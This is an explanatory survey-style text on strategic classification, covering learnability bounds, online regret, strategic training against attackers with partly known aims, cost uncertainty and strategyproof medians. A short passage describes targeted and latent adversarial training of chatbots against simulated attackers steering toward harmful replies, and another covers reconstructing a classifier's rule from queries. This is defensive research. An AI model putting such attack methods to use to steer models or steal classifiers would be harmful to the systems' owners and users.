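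Responses can also make a simple class complicated. Suppose there are ten types of people and 1,024 other nodes, with arrows that put each node within reach of a different group of the types. Each rule accepts exactly one of the 1,024 nodes. The ordinary VC dimension is 1, since no rule accepts two nodes. But the learner's choice of node also determines which group is accepted, and all 1,024 groups are possible, so $\hat d$ is at least 10. With more types and nodes, $\hat d$ can be arbitrarily large.

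### The strategic VC dimension

So far everyone has wanted acceptance. Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, let people want different things. Their examples include COVID-19 testing, which people with paid leave tended to want and some people without it tried to avoid for fear of losing income. Each person has a number $r$, the value of acceptance to her, which is negative if she would rather fail. She presents the features $z$ that maximise

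$$r\cdot\mathbf 1[h(z)=1]-c(z;x),$$

where $c(z;x)$ is the cost of changing $x$ to $z$. Let $R$ be the set of values that $r$ may take. The *strategic VC dimension* is the largest $n$ for which some $n$ people, with values of $r$ from $R$, can end up with every one of the $2^n$ possible patterns of acceptance and rejection as the learner varies its rule. If this number is finite, a sample of order $(n+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ is enough.

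The definition includes the older ones as special cases. With $R=\{0\}$, nobody has a reason to move, and the definition gives the ordinary VC dimension. With $R=\{1\}$, everyone wants acceptance equally. With $R=\{-r,r\}$, it equals the adversarial VC dimension, which Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal introduced in 2018 for attacks on inputs. The last equality holds because the definition does not involve true labels. Given any people with preferences of $r$ or $-r$, one can label those who want acceptance as unqualified and the rest as qualified, so that each is trying to cause an error.

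Both older dimensions can be far too low when some people value acceptance more than others. Suppose each rule accepts one of four nodes, acceptance is worth 1.5 to Ann and 2.5 to Ben, and the costs are as follows.

| Accepted node | Cost to Ann | Cost to Ben | Who gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Both |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Ann |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | Ben |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | Neither |

All four patterns occur, so the strategic VC dimension is at least 2. If acceptance were worth 1.5 to both, Ben would never get in, and if it were worth 2.5 to both, Ann always would. The adversarial dimension covers only equal stakes, so it doesn't count the extra patterns. Sundaram and colleagues extended the construction to $n$ people, where the strategic dimension is $n$ and the other two stay at 1.

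For linear rules with $d$ features, all three dimensions equal $d+1$, provided that $r$ is bounded, the cost is a norm (a measure of length) and the cost of a given change is the same for everyone. The cutoff example with loan applicants shows why. Responses only move the effective cutoff, to $t-0.2$ for people who want acceptance and to $t+0.2$ for people who want rejection. Either way, the learner has one number to find, and it needs about as much data against self-interested applicants as against an adversary, although the accuracy of the best cutoff differs.

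This agreement no longer holds when costs vary between people. The strategic VC dimension of linear rules can then be infinite, even when there are two features and everyone wants to be accepted.

Even when a small sample is enough, finding the best rule may take too much computation. If some linear rule fits honest data perfectly, standard software finds one quickly. Sundaram and colleagues proved that minimising the error on the sample is still feasible when people respond to the rule, provided that every unqualified person wants acceptance at least as much as any qualified person does and costs do not vary between people. The problem is NP-hard for arbitrary preferences. A conflict of interest therefore makes the computation easier, although it can make the errors worse. Their method also needs a training sample that records each person's $r$, which is as hard to obtain as the desired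 predictions in the insurance model.

### When a learnable class stays learnable

The example with 1,024 nodes needed many arrows. Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, showed that such examples always do. Let $k$ be the largest number of arrows leaving any node, and let $d$ be the ordinary VC dimension. The effective class then has a VC dimension of order at most $d\log(kd)$, so any class learnable from honest data stays learnable if $k$ is finite.

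Their proof is a short counting argument. Whether a person is accepted depends only on how the rule labels her own node and the $k$ or fewer nodes she can reach. So $n$ people involve at most $n(k+1)$ nodes, which a class of VC dimension $d$ can label in at most about $(nk)^d$ ways. If rules in the class can produce all $2^n$ patterns of acceptance, then $2^n$ is at most about $(nk)^d$, so $n$ is at most a constant multiple of $d\log(kd)$. The count doesn't depend on what people want, so it also covers an attacker with the same options.

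Some classes do need $\log k$ times as much data, but increasing $k$, the number of options per person, from a thousand to a million only doubles that factor.

A continuous feature such as income offers infinitely many options, so the bound gives no guarantee. Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026) proved in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* that even small moves along a line can harm learning. In a simple version of their construction, everyone can move by up to 1/3, and there is one rule for each set of whole numbers from 1 to $n$. The rule for the set $\{1,3\}$ accepts only the points 1.101 and 3.101, where the 1s in the first and third decimal places identify the set. The rule for $\{1,2\}$ accepts only 1.11 and 2.11.

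No two rules accept a point in common, so the ordinary VC dimension is 1. Now suppose there are $n$ people, at $1\tfrac13, 2\tfrac13, \dots, n\tfrac13$. The person at $1\tfrac13$ can reach everything from 1 to $1\tfrac23$ and is accepted exactly when the rule's set contains 1. The same holds for each of the others and their own integer, so the learner can accept any group of the $n$ people and reject the rest. Filmus and colleagues built a single class on the line whose VC dimension is 1 with honest data and infinite with responses, however short the permitted moves are.

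No lender would use such a rule, and the conditions of their other main theorem exclude it. The theorem shows that a class stays learnable if a single formula with a fixed number of adjustable constants describes every rule in it, and another formula describes which points each person can move to. The formulas may use arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms, as well as "for all" and "there exists". The theorem holds because a person is accepted after responding if *there exists* an accepted point within her reach, which a formula of the same kind can express.

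The theorem covers linear rules, decision trees and neural networks of fixed size with common activation functions, combined with most standard measures of distance. In its general form, it guarantees that a finite sample is enough for learning but gives no usable figure for the sample's size. Filmus and colleagues obtained explicit bounds on that size for formulas that use only "there exists".

### When people really improve

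All of these results assume that people only pretend to improve. If people truly improve, a finite strategic VC dimension no longer guarantees learnability, and Attias and colleagues model learning with improvements separately.

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose there are a million training courses, and all but one teach the skill a job requires. Nine in ten applicants have taken one course each, spread evenly over the million, and cannot take another. The rest have taken none and can take any course. Each rule in the hypothesis class rejects people without a course and recognises every course except one.

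If applicants without a course merely pretend to have taken one, they get in under every rule. The lowest error of any rule in the class is about 10%, and every rule comes extremely close to it because any two rules disagree about at most two courses. The ordinary and strategic VC dimensions are both 1.

If these applicants really take a course, the rule that leaves out the worthless course makes no errors, since everyone it attracts becomes qualified. But 10,000 past cases will almost certainly include nobody who took that course. Any other rule in the class recognises it, and if it is the easiest course, all the newcomers may choose it, giving an error of 10%. Recognising only the courses with a proven record would be worse, because most qualified applicants took other courses. There can be any number of courses, so no fixed sample size is enough.

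### Learning from a stream of people

In online learning, the person who arrives in round $t$ responds to the learner's current rule $h_t$. External regret compares the learner with the best single rule on the data that it actually received. But those data were responses to the learner's own rules, and a different rule would have drawn different ones. *Stackelberg regret* takes this into account:

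$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell\big(h_t(x_t^*(h_t)),y_t\big)-\min_{h\in H}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell\big(h(x_t^*(h)),y_t\big),$$

where $x_t^*(h)$ is what the person in round $t$ would present to rule $h$. External regret has $x_t^*(h_t)$ in both sums.

The two measures can pull in opposite directions, as Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, proved with a small example. There are two features between 0 and 1, and everyone can move by a distance of up to 0.1. The learner has only two rules. Rule $h$ accepts people whose features add up to at least 1, and rule $g$ accepts those whose second feature is at most half the first plus 0.25. The people come from four groups:

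| True features | Share | Qualified | Response to $h$ | Response to $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.5) | 5% | No | Moves, gets in | Moves, gets in |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 15% | No | Stays, gets in | Moves, gets in |
| (0.8, 0.9) | 5% | Yes | Stays, gets in | Stays, fails |
| (0.65, 0.3) | 75% | Yes | Moves, gets in | Stays, gets in |

Rule $h$ errs on 20% of people when it is in force, and rule $g$ errs on 25% when it is in force. External regret, however, compares the two rules' errors on the same responses.

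| | On responses to $h$ | On responses to $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Error of $h$ | 20% | 90% |
| Error of $g$ | 5% | 25% |

On either set of responses, $g$ makes fewer mistakes than $h$. The 90% arises because the largest group needs a slight change to satisfy $h$ and has no reason to make it while the learner is using $g$. A learner with low external regret must therefore use $g$ in nearly every round, and makes about 5 more mistakes per 100 rounds than it would with $h$. A learner with low Stackelberg regret must use $h$ in nearly every round, and its external regret then grows by about 15 per 100 rounds. In this setting, if a method keeps either kind of regret small, the other grows in proportion to $T$.

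The theorem means that a standard online method with a guarantee on external regret can settle on the wrong rule even though every comparison on its own data favours that rule. This is a worst-case result and does not imply that the two measures usually conflict.

Chen and colleagues designed an algorithm, Grinder, that controls Stackelberg regret without seeing true features. If people can move by at most $\delta$, their true features lie within $\delta$ of the reported ones, and any other report they could have made lies within $2\delta$ of the actual report. The learner can therefore work out what would have happened under any linear rule whose boundary is more than $2\delta$ from the report. In simulations of 1,000 rounds, Grinder beat EXP3, a standard method that learns only about the rule it has just used. But Grinder must compute volumes of regions in the space of rules, which quickly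 becomes infeasible as the number of features grows.

### How many mistakes the learner must make

Suppose some rule in the class would make no mistakes. Without manipulation, a learner with a finite list of rules can use the halving method, which follows the majority of the rules still consistent with the data. Each mistake eliminates at least half of those rules, so with 1,000 rules the learner makes fewer than ten mistakes.

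Manipulation can break the halving method completely. Suppose a graph has a hub and 1,000 spokes, and people at the hub can move to any spoke, while people at a spoke can move only to the hub. Each rule accepts a single spoke, and one of these rules is perfect. The people at the hub and at the spoke accepted by the perfect rule are therefore qualified, and everyone else is unqualified. At least 999 of the 1,000 rules reject any given node, so the majority rejects everyone. Rejecting a person from the hub is a mistake, but it eliminates no rules, because every rule would have accepted her once she moved to the spoke it accepts. The same mistake can therefore recur forever. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024) reported this failure in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* and looked for a replacement method.

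No deterministic learner does well on this graph. If it accepts nobody, an adversary sends someone from the hub. If it accepts the hub, the adversary sends an unqualified person from a spoke, who moves to the hub and is accepted. If it accepts only spokes, the adversary sends an unqualified person from one of the accepted spokes. Each mistake rules out at most one spoke, so the adversary can force 999 mistakes.

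Ahmadi and colleagues address this problem by having the learner accept a node when a small share of the rules, of order $1/k$, accepts it. If the learner then rejects a qualified person, only a small share of the rules accepted each node within her reach, so a large share of the rules was wrong about her. If it accepts an unqualified person, the share that was wrong may be only of order $1/k$. The number of mistakes is therefore at most of order $k\log|H|$ for a finite class $H$. Cohen and colleagues extended the method to infinite classes.

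For infinite classes, the *Littlestone dimension* $L$ replaces $\log|H|$. It is the largest number of rounds in which an adversary can choose inputs one at a time and label each either way, while some rule in the class always fits all the labels. The strategic Littlestone dimension is the same quantity for the effective class, and Cohen and colleagues proved that it is at most of order $L\log k$. How close a learner can get to this bound depends on what it observes and when.

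| What the learner sees | Mistakes, up to constant factors |
|---|---|
| Honest data | $L$ |
| True features before it chooses a rule | $L\log k$ |
| True or altered features, only afterwards | Between $Lk$ and $Lk\log k$ |

The lower figure in the last row is for deterministic learners. In the hub example, a learner that saw each person's true position first would make only one mistake: it would accept everyone from the hub and reject people from the spokes until one turned out to be qualified. With a separate training period, the timing does not matter, because the learner can accept everybody during training, which leaves nobody with a reason to alter anything. A lender already in business would make bad loans if it did this.

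### Unknown graphs and hidden rules

Lenders rarely know exactly what their applicants can change. Cohen and colleagues studied a learner that has a list $\mathcal G$ of possible graphs, one of them correct. During training, it sees a person's true features and then accepts everything except those, so that she has to follow one of her arrows, picked at random, and thereby reveals it. Choosing any graph that fits these observations would be a mistake, because a graph with far too many arrows fits them all. The learner instead picks the graph and the rule that fit the data with the fewest arrows. If some rule is perfect, it needs a number of examples of order

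$$\frac{d\log k+k\log|\mathcal G|}{\varepsilon},$$

ignoring smaller factors. Online, the uncertainty adds about $\log|\mathcal G|$ mistakes if the learner sees the true features first. If it sees the true and altered features only after announcing its rule, there are cases with $n$ graphs and $n$ rules in which any deterministic learner makes at least $n-1$ mistakes.

Applicants may also lack information about the rule. Hiding the rule as a defence also stops qualified people from adapting to it. In the cutoff example, a cutoff of 0.7 works only if applicants know it. If they all believe it is 0.5, the qualified ones with scores between 0.5 and 0.7 don't raise their scores and fail, and the error is 20%.

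Ahmadi and colleagues found a similar effect for learners that choose their rule at random in each round. If people see only the probabilities when they respond, the learner's regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, $T$. If they see which rule the learner has drawn, regret can grow more slowly, at about $T^{2/3}$, when the order of arrivals is fixed in advance.

In the example of the hub and its 1,000 spokes, the learner makes far fewer mistakes if it announces its random choice than if it keeps it secret. Suppose that moving is free and the learner draws one of the remaining spokes at random. If it announces the draw, people from the hub go to the accepted spoke, and an unqualified person from another spoke gets in only if the draw picks her spoke. The expected number of mistakes is below eight. If the draw stays secret, people go to the node with the best chance of acceptance.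 When that chance is below one half, the adversary sends someone from the hub, who will probably be rejected. Otherwise it sends an unqualified person who can use the same node. Whatever probabilities the learner chooses, it should expect to make about 500 mistakes.

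## Defending against opponents whose aims are only partly known

The designer of a camera that reads road signs may know roughly how much an attacker can alter a sign, but have only a vague idea of which mistake the attacker wants the camera to make. Adversarial training ignores that idea and prepares for whichever alteration does the most harm. Ehrenberg and colleagues proposed *strategic training*, which assumes the opponent can make the same alterations but uses what the designer knows to limit the aims it might have.

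Suppose the opponent can add to an input $x$ any change $\delta$ from a fixed set, such as all changes up to a certain size. Its utility $u(y,\hat y)$ is what it gains when the learner assigns the class $\hat y$ to an input whose true class is $y$. Faced with a rule $h$, it chooses

$$\delta_u\in\arg\max_{\delta}\ u\big(y,h(x+\delta)\big),$$

and it leaves the input alone if no change would raise its utility. The learner doesn't know $u$, but it can list the utilities it considers possible. This list is the incentive uncertainty set $\mathcal U$, and the learner looks for the rule that does best against the worst utility in it:

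$$\min_h\ \max_{u\in\mathcal U}\ \mathbb E\big[\ell\big(h(x+\delta_u),y\big)\big].$$

If the only member of $\mathcal U$ is the utility that is zero everywhere, the problem is ordinary training. If $\mathcal U$ contains every possible utility, one of them equals the learner's loss. No opponent can do more damage than one with that utility, so the problem becomes the min-max objective of adversarial training. For the insurer who knows the quote each customer wants, $\mathcal U$ has a single member.

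### Utility matrices

When there are only a few classes, a table can show the attacker's entire utility function. The table below is for an attacker who wants cars to go too fast, and a 1 marks a mistake that would benefit the attacker.

| True sign | Read as stop | Read as 30 | Read as 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary's matrix has a 1 everywhere off the diagonal, and an indifferent opponent's has only zeros.

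A learner may suspect several attackers with narrower aims, such as one that wants stop signs to pass as 80 and another that wants 30 to pass as 80, without knowing which it will face. It can train against the matrix above instead of against each attacker in turn. If either attacker can cause an error it wants on some picture, an attacker with that matrix can cause an error on the same picture. A rule's error rate against the matrix is therefore an upper limit on its error rate against every attacker whose 1s all appear in it. Ehrenberg and colleagues call such a utility dominating.

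Combining the matrices doesn't help if the suspected aims are too different. An attacker who wants to cause traffic jams would want an 80 sign to be read as a 30 sign, and either one to be read as a stop sign. Combining this attacker's matrix with the one above fills every off-diagonal entry, so the defender must guard against every misclassification, as with a fully adversarial opponent.

Matrices of this kind predate strategic training. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) weights each confusion by the harm it would do to whoever deploys the model. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) treats a zero in the matrix as a mistake that attackers have no significant incentive to cause. Harm and incentive often coincide, as when a stop sign is misread as an 80 sign, but not always. Misreading an 80 sign as a stop sign on a motorway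 could kill someone, even if no attacker has ever wanted to cause that mistake. A harm matrix would direct effort toward preventing attackers from causing it, but a utility matrix would not.

### Clean, strategic and adversarial error

For any rule, the error against a self-interested opponent lies between the error on unaltered data and the error against an adversary if two conditions hold. First, a correct classification must be worth 0 to the opponent, and every mistake must be worth at least 0. Second, the opponent must leave the input unchanged when it has nothing to gain by altering it.

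To see why, take one picture. If the rule classifies the unaltered picture correctly, its clean error is 0, and nothing the opponent does can make it lower. If the rule gets the picture wrong, the opponent will alter it only to get a prediction worth more than the present one. The present one is worth at least 0, so the new one is worth more than 0 and must be a mistake as well. In both cases the error is at least as high as without the opponent. It also can't exceed the adversary's, because the adversary picks the most harmful of the same changes. Averaging over all pictures gives

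$$R_{\text{clean}}(h)\ \le\ R_{u}(h)\ \le\ R_{\text{adv}}(h).$$

This holds for every $u$ in $\mathcal U$, so it holds for the worst of them, and the best attainable errors follow the same order.

Suppose the camera reduces each picture to a score, and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Signs for 30 score below 0.5, signs for 80 score 0.5 or more, and an attacker can shift a score by up to 0.2. The learner reads a sign as 80 if its score reaches a cutoff.

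| Cutoff | No attack | Wants 30 read as 80 | Wants 80 read as 30 | Wants any mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% |

An opponent who wants every sign read as 80 violates the first condition, because it benefits when an 80 sign is read correctly. Like the loan applicants who all want acceptance, it would remove every error at a cutoff of 0.7. Ehrenberg and colleagues also considered opponents who rank all the classes from best to worst, who can also correct some of the learner's mistakes.

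### The image experiments

Strategic training works like adversarial training, except that it alters each training image to raise the opponent's utility instead of the network's loss.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the adversarially trained ResNet18 was on average 24 points more accurate against opponents with one target label per class than against an adversary. The opponents had the same power as the adversary and faced the same network, so the difference comes entirely from their narrower aims. A defence better matched to those aims might also recover some of the 13 points of accuracy that adversarial training had taken away on unaltered pictures.

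Strategic training realised part of this potential. Networks trained for the opponent they later faced generally did better against it than adversarially trained ones, and even mild knowledge of the opponent's aims helped. The gain depended on how those aims related to the classes, possibly because some classes are easier to separate than others. Dogs and cats are already hard for a network to tell apart, and many pictures lie close to the boundary the learner must defend against an opponent who wants dogs to pass as cats. Few pictures of dogs lie near the trucks, so the learner has much less to defend against an opponent who wants dogs to pass as trucks.

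Strategic training did not always give higher clean accuracy than adversarial training. When the opponent's aims followed the meaning of the classes, ResNet18 scored 78.9% on unaltered pictures after strategic training and 79.8% after adversarial training. This is consistent with the ordering of errors, which compares one rule's errors against different opponents, not the accuracy of two trained networks on clean data.

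Strategically trained networks also tend to be less accurate than adversarially trained ones against a true adversary, because they were not trained to resist the mistakes that the utility matrix leaves out. But on GTSRB, a collection of German road signs, the strategically trained network sometimes beat the adversarially trained one even against the adversary. This could not happen if adversarial training found the best possible rule for its objective. In practice, adversarial training searches a huge space of networks using imperfect simulated attacks and limited data, so an easier training problem can lead to a better network.

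Whether to train a model to resist attacks depends on how common they are. Compared with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points on unaltered pictures and raised it by 45.5 points on pictures altered by the adversary. If a share $p$ of the pictures come from an adversary, adversarial training has the higher average accuracy only when $45.5p$ exceeds $13.3(1-p)$, that is, when $p$ is above about 23%. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that many attacks are too unlikely to justify robust models, or that measures outside the model deal with them better. Average accuracy is the wrong measure, though, when a single error, such as misreading a stop sign, can kill someone.

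### When the learner is wrong about the aim

The main objection to strategic training is that the learner may be wrong about the opponent's aim. In the road-sign example, a learner trained on the assumption that attackers want 30 read as 80 has no reason to prefer any of the three cutoffs, since all three give a 20% error if the assumption is right. If it chooses 0.7 and the attackers actually want 80 read as 30, it misreads 40% of signs, as many as it would against an adversary.

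A learner that is unsure of the opponent's aim can add the opposite aim to $\mathcal U$. The larger of the errors under the two aims is 20% at a cutoff of 0.5, 30% at 0.6 and 40% at 0.7, so the learner chooses 0.5. This doesn't increase the error under the aim the learner thought likely, because 0.5 was already one of the best cutoffs for that aim. More often, each added aim raises the error the learner can guarantee.

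The 20% guarantee assumes that all the attackers share one of the two aims. If some want 30 read as 80 and others want 80 read as 30, each group may happen to control the pictures where the mistake it wants is possible, and the error can reach 40%. Training against a dominating utility is safe whether or not the attackers share an aim. But the dominating utility for these two aims is the adversary's, which gives an error of 40% at every cutoff, so there is no reason to choose 0.5.

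The set should also include mistakes the opponent would settle for. An attacker who wants a crash might prefer that a stop sign be read as a speed limit of 80, but if the network resists that, a reading of 30 may do nearly as well. If the matrix included only the attacker's favourite mistake, the attacker could switch to another. Ehrenberg and colleagues discuss inferring an opponent's utility as well as assuming it. Inference has the same problem, because past attacks show only which mistakes were worth causing against the old defence.

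A defence against one aim sometimes helps an opponent with another. Gaikwad (2026), in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, gives the example of a fraud filter that may send up to 30% of transactions to manual review instead of accepting or rejecting them. The best defence against an opponent who knows the filter's rule and wants a transaction just inside the boundary to go through is to review everything close to the boundary. But those reviews help an opponent who doesn't know the rule and sends queries to reconstruct it, because each one is a hint that the boundary is near. Gaikwad shows that reviewing transactions at random would protect the rule much better.

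In the worst case, an opponent needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ queries to reconstruct the rule to within an error $\varepsilon$ when reviews are random, but only $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ when reviews are near the boundary, where $d$ is the VC dimension. For an error of 0.1%, the difference is roughly a hundredfold, ignoring constants. The gap can disappear in easy cases, such as a rule based on a single risk score, where the opponent can locate the threshold using only the ordinary answers. A filter that faces both opponents can mix the two policies, but any mixture gives up some protection against each.

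Adversarial training is the safer choice when the learner has no good evidence about its opponents' aims, when those aims vary widely, or when a mistake that opponents supposedly don't want would be disastrous.

### When the cost of manipulation is unknown

A learner can know what people want and still misjudge how much they will change to get it. Podimata notes that most research assumes the learner knows what these changes cost. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) studies a learner that doesn't know the costs and must commit to a single rule, with no chance to observe the responses and adjust. Its examples include financial regulation and vaccination during an epidemic.

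A learner who plans for one assumed cost provably has no useful guarantee if the assumption is even slightly wrong. For any two different costs in a broad family, there is a population for which a perfect classifier exists under each cost, but every classifier that is perfect under one cost does badly under the other.

An example with a single score shows how the proof works. Suppose that 90% of applicants are unqualified and score 0.49, and the other 10% are qualified and score 0.51. If people can raise their scores by up to 0.20, the unqualified can reach 0.69 and the qualified 0.71, so a perfect cutoff must lie between those scores. If the limit is 0.25, the cutoff must lie between 0.74 and 0.76. A lender who plans for 0.20 when the limit is really 0.25 accepts everyone and is wrong about 90% of them. A lender who makes the opposite mistake rejects everyone and is wrong about 10%. The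 smaller the mistake about the limit, the closer together the two groups must be for this to happen, but some such population exists for a mistake of any size.

The second lender was being cautious when it assumed that applicants could easily change their data and would change it a lot. But a cutoff set too high because of this assumption shuts out qualified people who must change their data to be approved.

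Few real populations are this awkward. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, planning for 0.20 and meeting 0.25 costs only five percentage points. To see what happens in a more natural case, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld took two equally large groups with normally distributed features. Let $a$ be the distance from each group's centre to the midpoint between the groups, and let $e$ be the learner's mistake about how far people can move towards acceptance, both in standard deviations. The extra error is

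$$\Phi(a)-\tfrac12\big[\Phi(a-e)+\Phi(a+e)\big],$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With $a=2$, the right cost gives an error of 2.3%. A mistake of half a standard deviation adds 1.4 percentage points, and a mistake of two adds 22.7.

A small error in estimating a low cost can cause a large error in predicted movement, because the distance people can move depends on the inverse of the cost. If acceptance is worth 1 and a feature costs 1.00 per unit, an estimate of 1.01 changes the predicted movement from 1 unit to 0.99. If the true cost is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.02, the learner is again off by 0.01 but expects people to move 50 units when they can move 100. The features with the lowest costs therefore need the most accurate estimates. Mistakes can also add up across features, and in some of Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's examples the extra error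 rises quickly towards 50 points as features are added.

#### Planning for a range of costs

The remedy they propose has the same form as strategic training, with a set $\mathcal C$ of possible costs in place of a set of possible aims:

$$\min_h\ \max_{c\in\mathcal C}\ R^c(h),$$

where $R^c(h)$ is the risk of rule $h$ when people respond at cost $c$.

Suppose that true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, applicants above 0.5 are qualified, and everyone can raise their score by up to $s$, which is known only to lie between 0.1 and 0.3. A cutoff of $t$ then misclassifies a fraction $|t-0.5-s|$ of applicants. The cutoff with the smallest worst-case error is 0.7, which misclassifies at most 10%. Planning for the largest shift, 0.3, gives a cutoff of 0.8 and an error of up to 20%. If unqualified applicants outnumber qualified ones nine to one, with each group spread evenly over its half of the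 scale, the best cutoff rises to 0.78, because setting it too low causes more errors than setting it too high by the same amount. Its error is at most 3.6%, compared with up to 18% for a cutoff of 0.7.

With many features, the set $\mathcal C$ could be enormous, but its effect on a linear rule $\beta$ comes down to one number. The most that anyone can raise their score is

$$u_*\,\|\beta\|_*,$$

where $u_*$ is the longest move worth making and $\|\beta\|_*$ measures how sensitive the rule is to change, counting cheap features more heavily. To find the worst cost for a given rule, an algorithm only has to search over this number. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's method alternates between finding the worst cost and improving the rule. It replaces the error rate with a smoother loss, called the strategic hinge loss, and adds a penalty on $\|\beta\|_*$ so that the search can't get stuck in a poor local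 minimum. After $T$ steps, the distance from the best value of this penalised loss is of order $1/\sqrt T$. The work is entirely theoretical, and the guarantee applies only if the true cost is in $\mathcal C$.

#### Costs that depend on the rule

A learner's decisions can also change the costs people face later. When American colleges made admissions tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic, demand and prices for test preparation fell, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) models a college that chooses a rule in each of two years. The college knows the first year's costs, and its first rule determines the range of possible costs in the second year.

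In simulations, some of which used real admissions and price statistics, a college that considered how its first-year rule would affect the second year accepted a somewhat worse result in the first year to be better protected in the second. Its total loss was lower than that of a college that ignored this effect, partly because the first-year rule made later gaming more expensive. The college has to know how its rule shifts the range of gaming costs, which may be harder to estimate than the costs themselves.

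#### Leaving applicants in doubt

Uncertainty can help the learner if applicants are the ones who face it. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) let the learner announce a set of possible rules that includes the real one. They assume that applicants are cautious and make a change only if it would get them accepted under every rule in the set.

In the cutoff example, suppose a lender announces that the cutoff is somewhere between 0.5 and 0.8, and then uses 0.5. Applicants who can shift by at most 0.3 can't get from below 0.5 to 0.8, so the unqualified ones stay where they are and fail. The qualified ones' true scores are enough to pass. The error is zero whether people can shift by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, and the lender doesn't need to know which. But many qualified applicants will go to the trouble of raising their scores unnecessarily, and an unqualified applicant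 willing to gamble on the cutoff being 0.5 will get in. Hikri and Rosenfeld add a regulator who limits how vague the announcement may be.

### Text and larger models

Ehrenberg and colleagues left text data for future work, and later research has mostly used small models. Hikri and Rosenfeld study linear classifiers with simulated users. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* trains small neural networks, with two hidden layers of 128 units each, on tabular data such as customer and employee records. Its simulated people all want to be accepted, and the learner knows what it costs them to change their features.

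Its results still show a risk in how researchers test defences. Nobody can calculate the exact best response to a neural network, so experiments use an approximation. On records of bank customers, a standard approximation found a successful change for 0.4% of people. A better one, which looks for the easiest change that gets a person accepted, found one for 12.8%. A defence tested only against the weaker approximation would look much safer than it is. Training that took account of how these responses shift with the network had the highest accuracy on six of nine datasets and tied on another, but it beat ordinary training by less than five percentage points on every dataset.

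Gaikwad's experiments come closer to text, because four of the seven tasks used classifiers built on a small language model that turned each text into a list of numbers. Across the seven tasks, an opponent who received both the classifier's answer and the nearest input that would have changed that answer could reconstruct the classifier's boundary with up to 200 times fewer queries than a published method that sees only answers. These experiments concern stealing a classifier's rule and don't test training against a set of possible aims.

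Developers of large language models have independently adopted part of this idea. Someone who attacks a chatbot usually wants a particular harmful answer and has no use for one that is merely wrong. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) therefore describes training against a simulated attacker that pushes the model towards a specified harmful reply. The model learns to make a safe reply more likely under that attack and the harmful one less likely. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) applies the attack to the model's internal activations instead of its input. The untargeted attack steers the model away from the desired behaviour in any direction, while the targeted attack steers it towards a chosen undesirable behaviour.

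The targeted version corresponds to a utility matrix with a single 1 in each row. To use it, developers need examples of the behaviour that attackers want, and they can only guess whether resistance to those examples will carry over to requests they did not anticipate. They may also have to mix in harmless data to keep training stable and limit effects on the model's other behaviour.

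## Sources who misreport training data to move the model

Some sources change their data before training, whereas the applicants and attackers discussed so far mostly changed their inputs after the learner had chosen a rule. The fashion chain Zara predicts weekly demand at its shops partly from store managers' requests, so a manager who requests more coats than she needs alters the data behind the prediction. *Incentive compatible regression learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010) cites researchers who believed that managers often did this, particularly when they expected a popular item to run short.

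Such a source cares about the trained model, and most of all about what it predicts for her. Misreporting carries no penalty or expense for her, so the learner can't rely on either to limit it. But the learner can choose a training method that makes honest reporting her best strategy.

### Means and medians

Five people share an office and want the thermostat at 18, 19, 20, 22 and 26 degrees. The building manager sets it to the mean of their requests, which is 21 if everyone is honest. The person who wants 22 can ask for 27 instead, which raises the mean to 22.

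If the manager uses the median, honest requests give 20. The person who wants 22 is above that, so asking for 27, or even 50, leaves the median where it was. She can change the result only by asking for less than 20, which would make the room colder. Similarly, the people who want 18 or 19 can change the result only by making the room warmer, and the person who wants 20 already has it.

This argument holds for any *single-peaked preferences*. Each person has one favourite value, the peak, and of any two values on the same side of it she prefers the nearer. The two sides need not matter equally to her, so she may mind cold far more than heat. The median is then strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. It is also group strategyproof, which means that no coalition can misreport to benefit one member without hurting another.

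The median loses some accuracy. The squared distances from the five true wishes add up to 45 at the median of 20 degrees and to 40 at the mean of 21. The median always lies within one standard deviation of the mean, so using it instead of the mean can at most double this sum.

The manager still has a little freedom in choosing the method. Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that every strategyproof method that treats all sources alike takes the median of the reports and some fixed extra numbers, called phantoms. A manager who wants to save on heating could add two phantom requests for 17 degrees. This would lower the result to 19 and still give nobody a reason to lie.

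### When each source wants a model that fits its own data

Dekel and colleagues extended this question from single numbers to models. Source $i$ has its own view $o_i(x)$ of the right label for each input, and a distribution $\rho_i$ that describes how much it cares about each input. Its loss from a model $f$ is

$$R_i(f)=\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho_i}\big[\ell(f(x),o_i(x))\big].$$

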